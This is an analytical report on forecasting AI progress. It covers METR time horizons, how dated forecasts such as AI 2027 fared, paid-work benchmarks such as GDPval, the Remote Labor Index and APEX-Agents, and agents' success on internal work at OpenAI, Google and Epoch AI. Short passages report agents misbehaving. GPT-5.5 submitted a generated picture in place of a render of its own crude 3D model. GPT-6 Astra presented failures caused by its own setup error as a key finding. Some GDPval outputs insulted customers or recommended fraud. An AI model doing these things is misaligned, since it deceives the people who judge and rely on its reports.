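Claims that progress has sped up are especially sensitive to assumptions about how difficult the tests are. When METR recalculated Anthropic's acceleration under different assumptions, the result ranged from 1.1 times the earlier rate, which is barely an acceleration, to 2.9 times, according to 凤凰网.

Lewis raises a similar doubt about 2024, when both time horizons and the Epoch index began to climb faster. In METR's suite, models were moving from very short tasks to longer ones, which may separate strong and weak models more sharply. The Epoch index was adding many new reasoning tests just as reasoning models appeared. The two measures may therefore share a distortion rather than confirm each other, although Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

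A defender of time horizons can reply that human working time is a natural unit. It has a true zero, so two hours is exactly twice one hour, and employers pay for labour by the hour. Cotra calls time horizons the most useful framework for making benchmark performance intuitive. Even Lewis accepts that an agent that can handle tasks twice as long might reasonably count as twice as productive, though not twice as intelligent.

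Stating a forecast in terms of task length gives it a definite meaning. Researchers can test the claim that agents will have an even chance of completing 167-hour software tasks by September 2027 without agreeing on what ability is. But a meaningful unit is no reason to expect the trend to continue. The percentage of tasks solved also has a clear meaning, and extending its trend in a straight line soon gives values above 100%. The only support for extending the exponential trend in task length is that it has held so far, together with whatever is known about its causes.

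Human time is also a less natural unit for the very long tasks that forecasts are starting to cover. METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers showed that a task's length depends on who does it. On long projects, it also depends on how many people do it. Ten people might finish a 2,000-hour project in little more than five weeks. One of Cotra's colleagues has therefore proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. This measure has been very similar to solo hours for tasks of up to about 20 hours, but the two may diverge for longer tasks. Horizons in solo hours could then rise sharply because the longer tasks are bigger without being harder.

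### How dated forecasts have turned out

The best evidence on extrapolation is how earlier forecasts fared. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. Some were accomplished forecasters, and 73% reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. As a group they were more optimistic about AI progress than most people, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

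The table compares their median forecasts with the results, and adds a prediction from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025.

| Forecast | Predicted | Actual | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% | Too high |
| Survey: SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| Survey: RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Close |
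| Survey: FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Close |
| Survey: OSWorld (computer use) | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Survey: Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Survey: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |

Both forecasts that were too high were for SWE-bench Verified. Some respondents had argued that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of a benchmark's range, and that developers were training their models to do well on this one. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* pointed out the shortfall in 2025. But scores passed 85% in the first half of 2026, so *AI 2027* was too early by roughly six months to a year, a smaller error than the ten-point miss suggests.

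Many respondents did not extend the existing trend in Cybench scores. They reasoned that the test was hard, or that companies would be reluctant to publish high scores for hacking. Simple extrapolation might have been more accurate.

The survey gave respondents an outdated starting revenue figure of $4.7 billion, but correcting it would not have made their forecast accurate. Epoch AI calculates that even the correct figure of $6.4 billion, tripled in a year, would have come to only $19.2 billion. The respondents were right about most benchmarks but underestimated revenue by half, which suggests that an accurate forecast of benchmark scores does not guarantee an accurate forecast of their economic effects.

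Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project also graded *AI 2027* as a whole and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Such a grade can depend heavily on which prediction is used for comparison. For example, progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of a typical run of the group's original model (1.04 times its pace) but well behind the curve the group had published (0.66 times its pace), which contained an error.

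In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to 70–90%. They had also dropped old predictions from the evaluation, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the higher grade alone does not show that events had moved closer to the forecast. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from another forecast, a 2024 essay that expected human-level general AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, four as open or too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

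A careful extrapolation can quickly seem out of date, as Cotra's January 2026 forecast did. At the time, the longest measured horizon was about five hours, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Of the suite's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least once and four reliably. In March, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year.

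METR's November figure of 27 hours is very close to the January median and far below the March guess. This does not settle which forecast was better, because the new tasks are harder, the figure covers only public models, and METR's estimates for a single model in June ranged from 11 to more than 270 hours. But it does show that a forecaster can overreact to one surprising result, especially one measured with so much uncertainty.

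The AI Futures Project pushed its forecasts back during 2025 and brought them forward during 2026. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group's latest revision, in November, concerns a more demanding milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher", which is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this an even chance of happening before 2029. Now all the authors consider it likely in 2027, provided that nobody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

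The main reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic. In August, even the most aggressive model from Lifland and colleagues gave a less than 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by November. If METR's estimate is right, that model badly underestimated the speedup. The group then applied several methods to the new evidence. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives July or September 2027, and extending reported gains in researchers' productivity gives mid-2028.

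The forecast dates are fairly close together, but the methods are not independent, because several rely on evidence from Anthropic. If METR overestimated the acceleration at Anthropic, or if it is not happening at other companies, several of the dates would be later.

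## Tests built from paid work

Most of the trends that forecasters extrapolate come from software tasks that a computer can score. Since 2025, several groups have built tests from work that people do for pay, from price quotes to engagement rings. These tests should be a better guide to jobs and wages than coding scores, but their results differ widely. In October 2025, the best model on one test matched or beat professionals on nearly half the tasks, while the best agent on another could do only 2.5% of the projects. Much of this gap arises because the tests take their tasks from different sources and define success differently.

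### How three tests obtain and judge their tasks

For GDPval, OpenAI's researchers took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they picked the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages, 44 in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. In one task, the model acts as an account manager at a medical equipment maker, preparing a quote for a prospective client. It receives the client's request and a price list, and has to find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and return a spreadsheet.

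Experts in the same occupation compare unlabelled work from the model and a professional. The usual score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. The judging is partly a matter of taste, since Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed only 71% of the time. It is also not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok's work occasionally included its name.

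The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025). The freelancers received an average of $41 for each past project they handed over. In one project, a client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The agent gets the client's brief, a photograph and a table of measurements, and must deliver a 3D model and realistic images in rose and yellow gold.

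Three people compare each of the agent's results with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a "reasonable client" would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the freelancer. The researchers had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

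*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) comes from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on simulated projects, with one expert playing the client. They produced 33 "worlds" of emails, spreadsheets and slides, with an average of 166 files each. Experts wrote 480 tasks that an agent can do only by using those files. In one short task, the agent must calculate a listed company's price-earnings ratio by finding the share price in the right valuation model and the earnings per share in the right annual accounts.

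Another AI model checks the agent's answer against about four criteria, and the agent passes only if the answer meets them all. When experts graded a sample independently, the AI judge agreed with them on 98.5% of the criteria. GDPval's experts agree with each other far less often, but judging which of two reports is better is much harder than checking, for example, whether a ratio is right to two decimal places.

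| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by professionals | 240, mostly past freelance jobs | 480, written for simulated projects |
| Main kinds of work | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Design, 3D models, video, audio | Banking, consulting, corporate law |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| The agent receives | Instructions and any files it needs | Client's brief and input files | Instructions and many files, most of them irrelevant |
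| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Three trained evaluators | An AI model with a list of criteria |
| Success | At least as good as the professional's work | At least as good, and acceptable to a client | Every criterion met |
| Top score | 74% (February 2026) | 41.3% (November 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |

The three top scores measure different things. The experts who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks tested them on leading models during writing and could make the tasks harder, which lowers the scores. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of ordinary work.

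### GDPval and APEX-Agents since their release

GDPval's first leader, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), the highest score Brand and Burnham list. That score predates Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so current models would probably do better. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which an AI model compares the work of different models. This version ranks the models, but it can't measure how close the best one is to a professional because it includes no human work.

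Reviewing a model's work and redoing its failures reduces the savings from using it. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a professional's work on a task costs $361 on average, and that an expert needs 109 minutes, worth $86, to review a model's attempt. With GPT-5's win rate of 39%, trying the model once and redoing the failures by hand costs 86 + 0.61 × 361, or about $306, a saving of 15%. The model appears 474 times cheaper if only its fee is compared with the professional's wage. If the expert could use 74% of the results, the average cost would fall to about $180 plus the fee.

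This calculation counts the model's work as useless whenever it lost to the professional's. When a second group of experts examined GPT-5's losses, they most often called them acceptable but weaker than the human version. They rated about 29% as bad or worse, including roughly 3% as catastrophic, for example because the model had insulted a customer or recommended fraud. The calculation therefore undervalues the many usable results and ignores the harm the few dangerous ones could do.

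On APEX-Agents, the top score rose from 24.0% in January 2026, for Gemini 3 Flash, to 30% in February, for Claude Opus 4.6. In January, the agents were inconsistent across repeated attempts. GPT-5.2 succeeded at least once in eight attempts on 40% of the tasks, but no agent succeeded in all eight on more than 13.4%. Later scores may not be directly comparable because the test conditions have changed. According to *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), the public leaderboard uses maximal reasoning and the latest set of tools, which gained connections to financial data in July.

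### The Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 41.3%

The RLI record rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. The harness changed too, so the rise does not come from better models alone.

| Date | Leader | Automation rate | Who reported it | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | CAIS and Scale AI | Manus's own |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | CAIS and Scale AI | Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product |
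| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | CAIS, with human judging by Scale | Claude Code with desktop control and a second agent as critic |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | Anthropic | High reasoning effort |

In the first evaluation, Manus completed six of the 240 projects, mostly cheap ones, which together were worth $1,720 out of almost $144,000. Agents often failed for elementary reasons, such as delivering eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. More than a third of the results were incomplete, and about 18% contained corrupted files.

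The low scores were partly due to the test harness. Brand and Burnham report that models initially had only an hour per project and little of the software that designers use. CAIS and Scale then extended the time limit and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%, so these changes evidently helped models of that period very little.

For the July evaluation, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, a graphics processor if the task needed one, and up to 24 hours. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* also describes a "worker-critic loop", in which one agent does the work and another reviews it as a demanding client would, sending it back until the reviewer is satisfied or the budget runs out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5 because its developer charges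 more per token.

Fable 5 reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. CAIS first published 16.1% for Fable 5. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that US export controls had interrupted that earlier run after 218 projects, and that the rate would have been 14.6% if the agent had failed all the remaining projects.

CAIS found that the critic improved the results. But all three models in this round were new, so their scores do not show how much of the rise since February came from the harness. The difference between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a more capable model, because both had the same tools, although Fable 5 had three times the budget. If every run had used the full $150 budget, Fable 5 would have cost about $950 for each project it completed successfully, compared with an average freelance price of $633. Actual costs were lower, since CAIS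 set the limit so that few runs would reach it.

In the results table of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that model sets the newest record at 41.3%, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Three other models in the table scored between 17.9% and 21.3%, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21% each. The new record is directly comparable with July's result only if the harness, the budget and the judging stayed the same. Even so, completing two-fifths of these projects to a client's standard, rather than a fortieth, makes an agent a very different product.

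An AI judge can greatly inflate the automation rate. CAIS built one and tuned it until it agreed with human judges on earlier models, whose combined rate was 3.3%. On newer models, it gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. One project shows how this can happen. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that it had made with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. To notice this, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and agents are still weak at operating such programs.

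### Agents' Last Exam

A test that needs human judges is slow and expensive to run. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is designed to cover more occupations than GDPval while leaving nearly all the scoring to software. More than 250 experts contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks, yielding 1,490 tasks from 55 fields. The researchers keep about 90% of the tasks private to limit contamination. The agent works on a virtual computer with the professional software installed, and a program compares its output with a reference that the agent can't see. Many tasks have a condition that the agent must meet to score any points. For example, it scores zero if the cutting path it programs for a machine tool would cause a collision, however accurate the part would be.

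The test can include only tasks that a program can score. The researchers therefore accept the task of rebuilding an existing game so that it behaves like the original, but reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", even though a client is more likely to want a new game.

The best combination in the results, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness, fully solved 24.0% of the public tasks. Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code solved 22.0%. The researchers divide the tasks into three tiers:

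| Tier | Tasks | GPT-5.5 in Codex | Fable 5 in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 34.3% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 22.7% | 20.9% |
| Last-Exam (hardest) | 38 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

No combination of model and harness completed more than one of the 38 tasks in the hardest tier (2.6%), though GPT-5.5 earned an average of 11.2% in partial credit there. These results are weak evidence of what agents cannot do at the end of 2026, because a tier made up of the hardest tasks is bound to produce low scores and the results include no model newer than Fable 5.

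About three-quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which Sun and colleagues attribute mainly to missing professional knowledge. Agents also tended to write their own scripts where an expert would have used specialised software.

Fable 5 scored two and a half times as high as GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), but slightly lower on Agents' Last Exam. Different harnesses and budgets, and the RLI's emphasis on visual quality, may explain part of this. Because the two benchmarks rank the models differently, an employer could not have chosen between the models based on which was better at paid work in general.

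### Thousands of ratings by workers

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT study, provides the broadest evidence on paid tasks. The researchers started with the US Department of Labor's descriptions of each occupation's work and used GPT-4 to select the tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. They wrote two concrete examples of each task and gave each example to five of the study's more than 40 models. People with experience in the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see them. A 7 means the answer is minimally sufficient without edits, and a 9 means it is superior. The preliminary results cover more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings.

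The study's title refers to two ways AI might become able to do a job. In a "crashing wave", models quickly go from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding. In a "rising tide", they improve gradually on short and long tasks together. The more steeply success rates fall as tasks get longer, the more progress resembles a crashing wave.

Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fell very gradually as tasks grew longer. Their fitted curve implies that answers were at least minimally sufficient for about 63% of one-hour tasks and 56% of eight-hour tasks. On METR's software tasks, by contrast, GPT-5's success rate fell from 80% to 50% as tasks grew from 25 minutes to a little over two hours. Mertens and colleagues also found that newer models improved by about the same amount at every task length, gaining 8 to 11 percentage points a year between the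 second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025.

Because success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer, this gain raised the task length at which models succeed half the time from three or four hours to a week in little more than a year. The researchers estimate that this length doubles every 3.8 months. That growth is comparable to METR's trend, but a worker would have noticed only that about one more answer in ten was usable than a year before.

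Average success ranged from 47% in legal work to 73% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covers only the tasks that involve text. In about a quarter of the job families, success fell measurably as tasks got longer, by as much as 23 percentage points for a tenfold increase in length. The researchers found no reliable relation in the others. These figures compare levels of success, so they don't show whether AI is improving faster at some jobs than at others.

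The effect of task length varies across other tests. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer. For instance, current agents can't transcribe music, which a professional does quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. But on GDPval, win rates declined steadily with length. The gentle slope that Mertens and colleagues found is therefore common outside software but not universal.

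The workers' ratings are far higher than the RLI scores of the same period, mostly because the standard was lower and the tasks were easier for a language model. The researchers had preselected work that such models could help with, and the models only had to produce text. From their curve, the researchers estimate that only about 27% of answers to one-hour tasks are superior. If the trend continues, they expect average success of 80–95% by 2029 at the minimal standard, and near-perfect success several years later. They call this a particularly fast scenario because growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms may both slow.

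### How much of the labour market the tests cover

Wang and colleagues, who mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations, also measured how many kinds of work the benchmarks contain. According to *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of their study, they used a language model to match more than 10,000 test examples to 5,806 computer-based activities. GDPval covered 47.8% of the activities, the most of any single benchmark. All 43 together covered 56.5%, leaving the rest untested.

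A match shows that a benchmark contains an example of an activity, not that agents can do it. Coverage also depends on how work is classified. Sun and colleagues divide digital work into 55 fields and find that GDPval covers 16 of them and the Remote Labor Index covers 14. Agents' Last Exam covers all 55, but its makers drew up the list of fields and collected tasks to fill it.

### Whether these tests measure something of their own

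If newer models do better at everything, a test built from paid work may add little to a general index. Zhu found no separate economic ability in an August 2026 study. The study started from a leaderboard of 421 model configurations, each being one model at one reasoning setting, but its main analysis uses only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The four economic benchmarks are GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of customer service.

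In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a group of their own. Pupils who do well in one school subject, for example, usually do well in the rest, but if marks in physics, chemistry and biology also went together among pupils with the same overall average, that would be a sign of a separate scientific ability. Zhu removed the effect of release date from the scores, since newer models tend to be better at everything, and then looked for a similar group among the economic benchmarks. Only one general pattern was stronger than chance would produce, so the economic benchmarks failed this test.

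For the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one benchmark at a time and tried to predict them from the other eleven. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the differences between models on the hidden economic benchmarks, while summarising them as three partly separate abilities explained 81%. In the school example, separate results in science, languages and arts would similarly predict a physics mark a little better than the overall average would.

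The two tests disagree because they set different standards. With only 96 configurations, the structural test can detect a separate group only if it is quite distinct, while the predictive test requires only a small but consistent improvement. That improvement reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall. The improvement was also at least as large for the eight benchmarks unrelated to paid work. The scores therefore reflect more than one ability, but there is little sign that any of the extra ones is specifically economic.

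For ranking models, GDPval adds only a little to a general index. But Zhu put all the benchmarks on the same scale before the analysis, which removes differences in difficulty. In October 2025, GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 39% of GDPval's comparisons and on 1.7% of the Remote Labor Index. An employer needs to know about that difference, and no general index would have shown it. Zhu's results also do not extend to the other tests of paid work, because the analysis did not include the Remote Labor Index and too few models had scores on APEX-Agents.

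### What comes before and after the deliverable

In all these tests, the agent gets a finished set of instructions, works alone and submits its result once. Real requests are often vaguer. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to imitate this by cutting GDPval's instructions to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

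Clients also change their minds, and these tests leave out that part of the work. The Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require contact with the client or work in a team, and neither GDPval nor APEX-Agents lets anyone comment on a draft. Leaving out this feedback can make the tests harder for agents as well as easier. A jeweller can send a client a first sketch of a ring and correct any misunderstanding, whereas an agent on the index has to guess right the first time.

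The tests also leave out a company's own rules and history. APEX-Agents does include duplicate files and half-finished documents from unrelated projects, which an agent has to ignore. But Brand and Burnham point out that none of the three tests they reviewed requires the agent to consider the company's wider policies or strategy. For example, an agent writing a price quote may follow every instruction and still offer a discount that the sales director stopped allowing last month.

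These tests omit follow-up more completely than any other part of paid work. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) criticises tests such as GDPval for ending as soon as the agent reaches its goal, so they cannot show whether it recovers from unexpected failures or learns from earlier work. The Remote Labor Index leaves out jobs whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Some newer tests address these gaps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) connects professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned from earlier ones. It also describes another test, ClawMark, in which conditions change during several days of simulated work.

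Benchmarks can leave a large part of a job untested. Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers to design the APEX-Agents tasks, and found that they spent 47% of their time on core activities. The rest went to meetings, communication, administration, learning and unproductive time. An agent that passed every task would still leave much of their week unchanged, although a firm that delegated the core work might need fewer meetings about it.

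Because of gaps like these, Brand and Burnham expect high scores to lead to more delegation rather than fully automated jobs. Professionals would do less by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. Their view fits *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), in which Hong, Burnham and Bye found that the leading agents averaged 65% in a trial on Epoch AI's own work.

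Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all current remote work, without having merely adapted to the test, would probably have many of a person's general abilities and could also take over new jobs as they arise. But they accept that even a perfect score on their index would not guarantee this, because the index leaves out client contact and teamwork. The disagreement is mostly about whether agents will gain the abilities needed to deal with clients and colleagues as they get better at producing the work.

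## How agents do on real work inside organisations

A few AI developers and one research institute have begun to publish how well agents do on work that their own staff needed done. Most of these tasks were not designed as tests, and they can involve vague requests, unfinished code and a person who steps in halfway. Tests built from paid work mostly leave these features out. On this evidence, agents have improved quickly during 2026 but still fail at a large share of longer tasks without human help.

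### Delegated research at OpenAI

OpenAI published two reports in autumn 2026 on the agents its own researchers use. The September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), describes how the company first measured the agents' success. An AI agent classified the outcomes of tasks that researchers had delegated, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. METR instead timed people on most of its original tasks.

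OpenAI counted only tasks whose outcome the classifier could determine. This probably raises the success rate, because agents tend to do better on work that is easy to check, and it is easier to check that a program runs than that a research plan was sensible.

Researchers can also step in when an agent goes wrong. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If OpenAI had counted only unaided successes, the success rate on these tasks would have been less than half as high.

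The November report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts only unaided successes. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October finished 46% of delegated tasks that would take a human two to four hours without intervention, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI used an updated method for this comparison, so these rates are not directly comparable with those in the September report.

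Success rates varied more between types of work than between March and October. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve finished models. Both are technical tasks inside one company, so a single success rate for "AI research" would be a poor estimate of either.

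Researchers evidently find agents with these success rates useful. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a survey of 101 people in which the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the trade would break even if agents made the remaining 60% about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical and the respondents work for a company that sells agents, so studies that measure finished output are a better test.

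OpenAI is also an unusually favourable place to use agents. Its staff know the models well and pay almost nothing to use them, and much of their work resembles the tasks that developers train agents to do. An insurer or a hospital that bought the same agents would probably see lower success rates at first.

### How the choice of tasks moves the rate

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so better agents may not explain all of the rise from 23% to 46%. Suppose a team delegates only monitoring, where its agents succeed 79% of the time, and work on serving code, where they succeed 25% of the time. Even if the agents stay the same, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 52% when monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to half. The rate falls if the team instead comes to trust its agents more and gives them a larger share of the work on serving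 code.

The September report contains signs of both effects. Between January and August, agents' output on monitoring runs grew notably, which would raise the success rate if monitoring was already easy for them. But researchers also delegated longer and more high-level tasks, which could lower it. Sorting tasks by length removes part of this second effect, though a three-hour task in October may still demand more judgment than one in March.

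A change in the mix of tasks would have to be very large to explain the whole rise. With only the two types of work in the example, and no improvement in either, monitoring would have to grow from none of the tasks to 39% of them for the overall rate to reach 46%. OpenAI's researchers delegate many more types of work, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that at least part of the rise reflects better agents or more skilful use of them.

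People may also be supervising each agent less closely than before. According to The Rundown AI, more than two-thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once in October. Someone watching four agents will probably interrupt each one less often than someone watching one. Some tasks that would once have counted as assisted would then count as unaided successes, while others would fail because nobody noticed the mistake in time.

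The 46% success rate also covers only tasks that researchers thought worth handing to agents. In August, high-level planning still made up a minimal share of what agents produced at OpenAI. Agents would probably do worse on a random sample of all research work.

### Code changes at Google and office tasks at Epoch AI

Decrypt's article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says Google reported that about 88% of its code changes in October 2026 still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of its production code. A change counts towards the 88% whether an engineer wrote half of it or only redirected the agent once, so the figure measures how rarely agents work alone. An engineer who supervises an agent may still save a great deal of time.

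Google's finding that 12% of changes needed no human help cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46%. Google counted code changes, which can be anything from a corrected spelling to a new system, while OpenAI counted delegated tasks of a certain length.

Epoch AI's trial judges agents' work by whether the institute would accept it from an employee. For the October version, Hong and colleagues collected tasks that staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. They scored agents' results against the requirements they set for people. A score of 100% would mean Epoch AI could safely automate the task. The two highest-scoring agents, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

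A manager would still send back work that meets 65% of the requirements, and the missing 35% can be the hard part. For example, agents proposed promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the text limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reader who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, and someone would have had to examine the set-up to notice the error. In the delegation formula, this failure counts heavily against delegating because checking for it takes so much work.

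*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the models Epoch AI tried in November met the employee standard either, including the two that lead its index. But a pass mark can hide progress. An agent that meets 30% of the requirements in one trial and 90% in a later one fails both times, though an employee may need only minutes to fix the second result. Epoch AI also dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and the institute now partly automates that step in its daily work. If it keeps removing tasks once agents master them, agents could continue to fail every task in the trial while taking over more of the institute's work.

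### Work that depends on judgment

Hong and colleagues found that agents did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks requiring judgment or picking up a style from examples. Given many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, Fable 5.1 still put too much information into the ones it made. METR's November update examined the same weakness in AI research, which involves deciding which questions are worth asking before writing code.

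To design a good AI evaluation, a model has to choose an ability worth measuring and foresee how another model might pass the test without that ability. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks as well as on coding, although coding and optimisation tasks are the only ones on which models usually match or beat the skilled people tested. The judgement that no design was useful, like Epoch AI's pass mark, doesn't show improvement below the threshold. Managers need that judgement to decide whether to delegate the work today, but forecasters need to know how far below the threshold the designs fall and how fast they are improving.

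*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a test by researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, measures one kind of research judgment by asking a model to pick the better of two research proposals. Experienced AI safety researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals, on which the raters had strong preferences.

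Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and Baig and colleagues estimate that another human researcher would agree on 77%. With 92 pairs, the model's score has a standard error of about five percentage points, so it was probably better than guessing but clearly worse than a human researcher. However, the test measures agreement with current experts, so it would count a correct judgment as a mistake if the experts disagreed.

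OpenAI's interviews with its own researchers also suggest that agents' judgment is weak but improving. The Rundown AI reports that the researchers criticised the agents' research judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that came up in the interviews. For the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. These accounts rely on memory and cover only a sample of ideas, but agents had done hardly any of this work at the start of the year.

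### Naam's comparison of two horizons

Naam compares benchmark horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on the task length at which each company's agents succeed 80% of the time on internal work. Naam estimates the 80% horizon the same models would have on METR's tests by converting their Epoch Capabilities Index scores into hours, then divides that estimate by the horizon on internal work.

Naam also made the comparison with two other benchmark-based horizons, one from the *AI 2027* scenario and one for the most capable models on 1 September.

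| Source of the benchmark-based horizon | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores of the company's own models | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Index scores of the leading models, 1 September | 133 | 177 |

The last row is based on a horizon of 26.7 hours. Dividing that by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The same models' benchmark-based horizons in the first row would then be a little over six hours.

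OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check of the 12-minute figure. The table shows METR's type of curve fitted to the success rates for the two task-length groups in the November report, treating every task as if it had its group's middle length (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours). The last row shows the result if 15% of all requests were impossible for any agent, for example because a file was missing or the researcher's idea could not work.

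| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 80% horizon for possible tasks, if 15% are impossible | 17 minutes | 34 minutes |

The implied 80% horizon for October is close to Naam's figure. Both estimates are fragile, because a curve through two points fits them perfectly even if its shape is wrong, and because 16 minutes is far shorter than the tasks used to estimate it.

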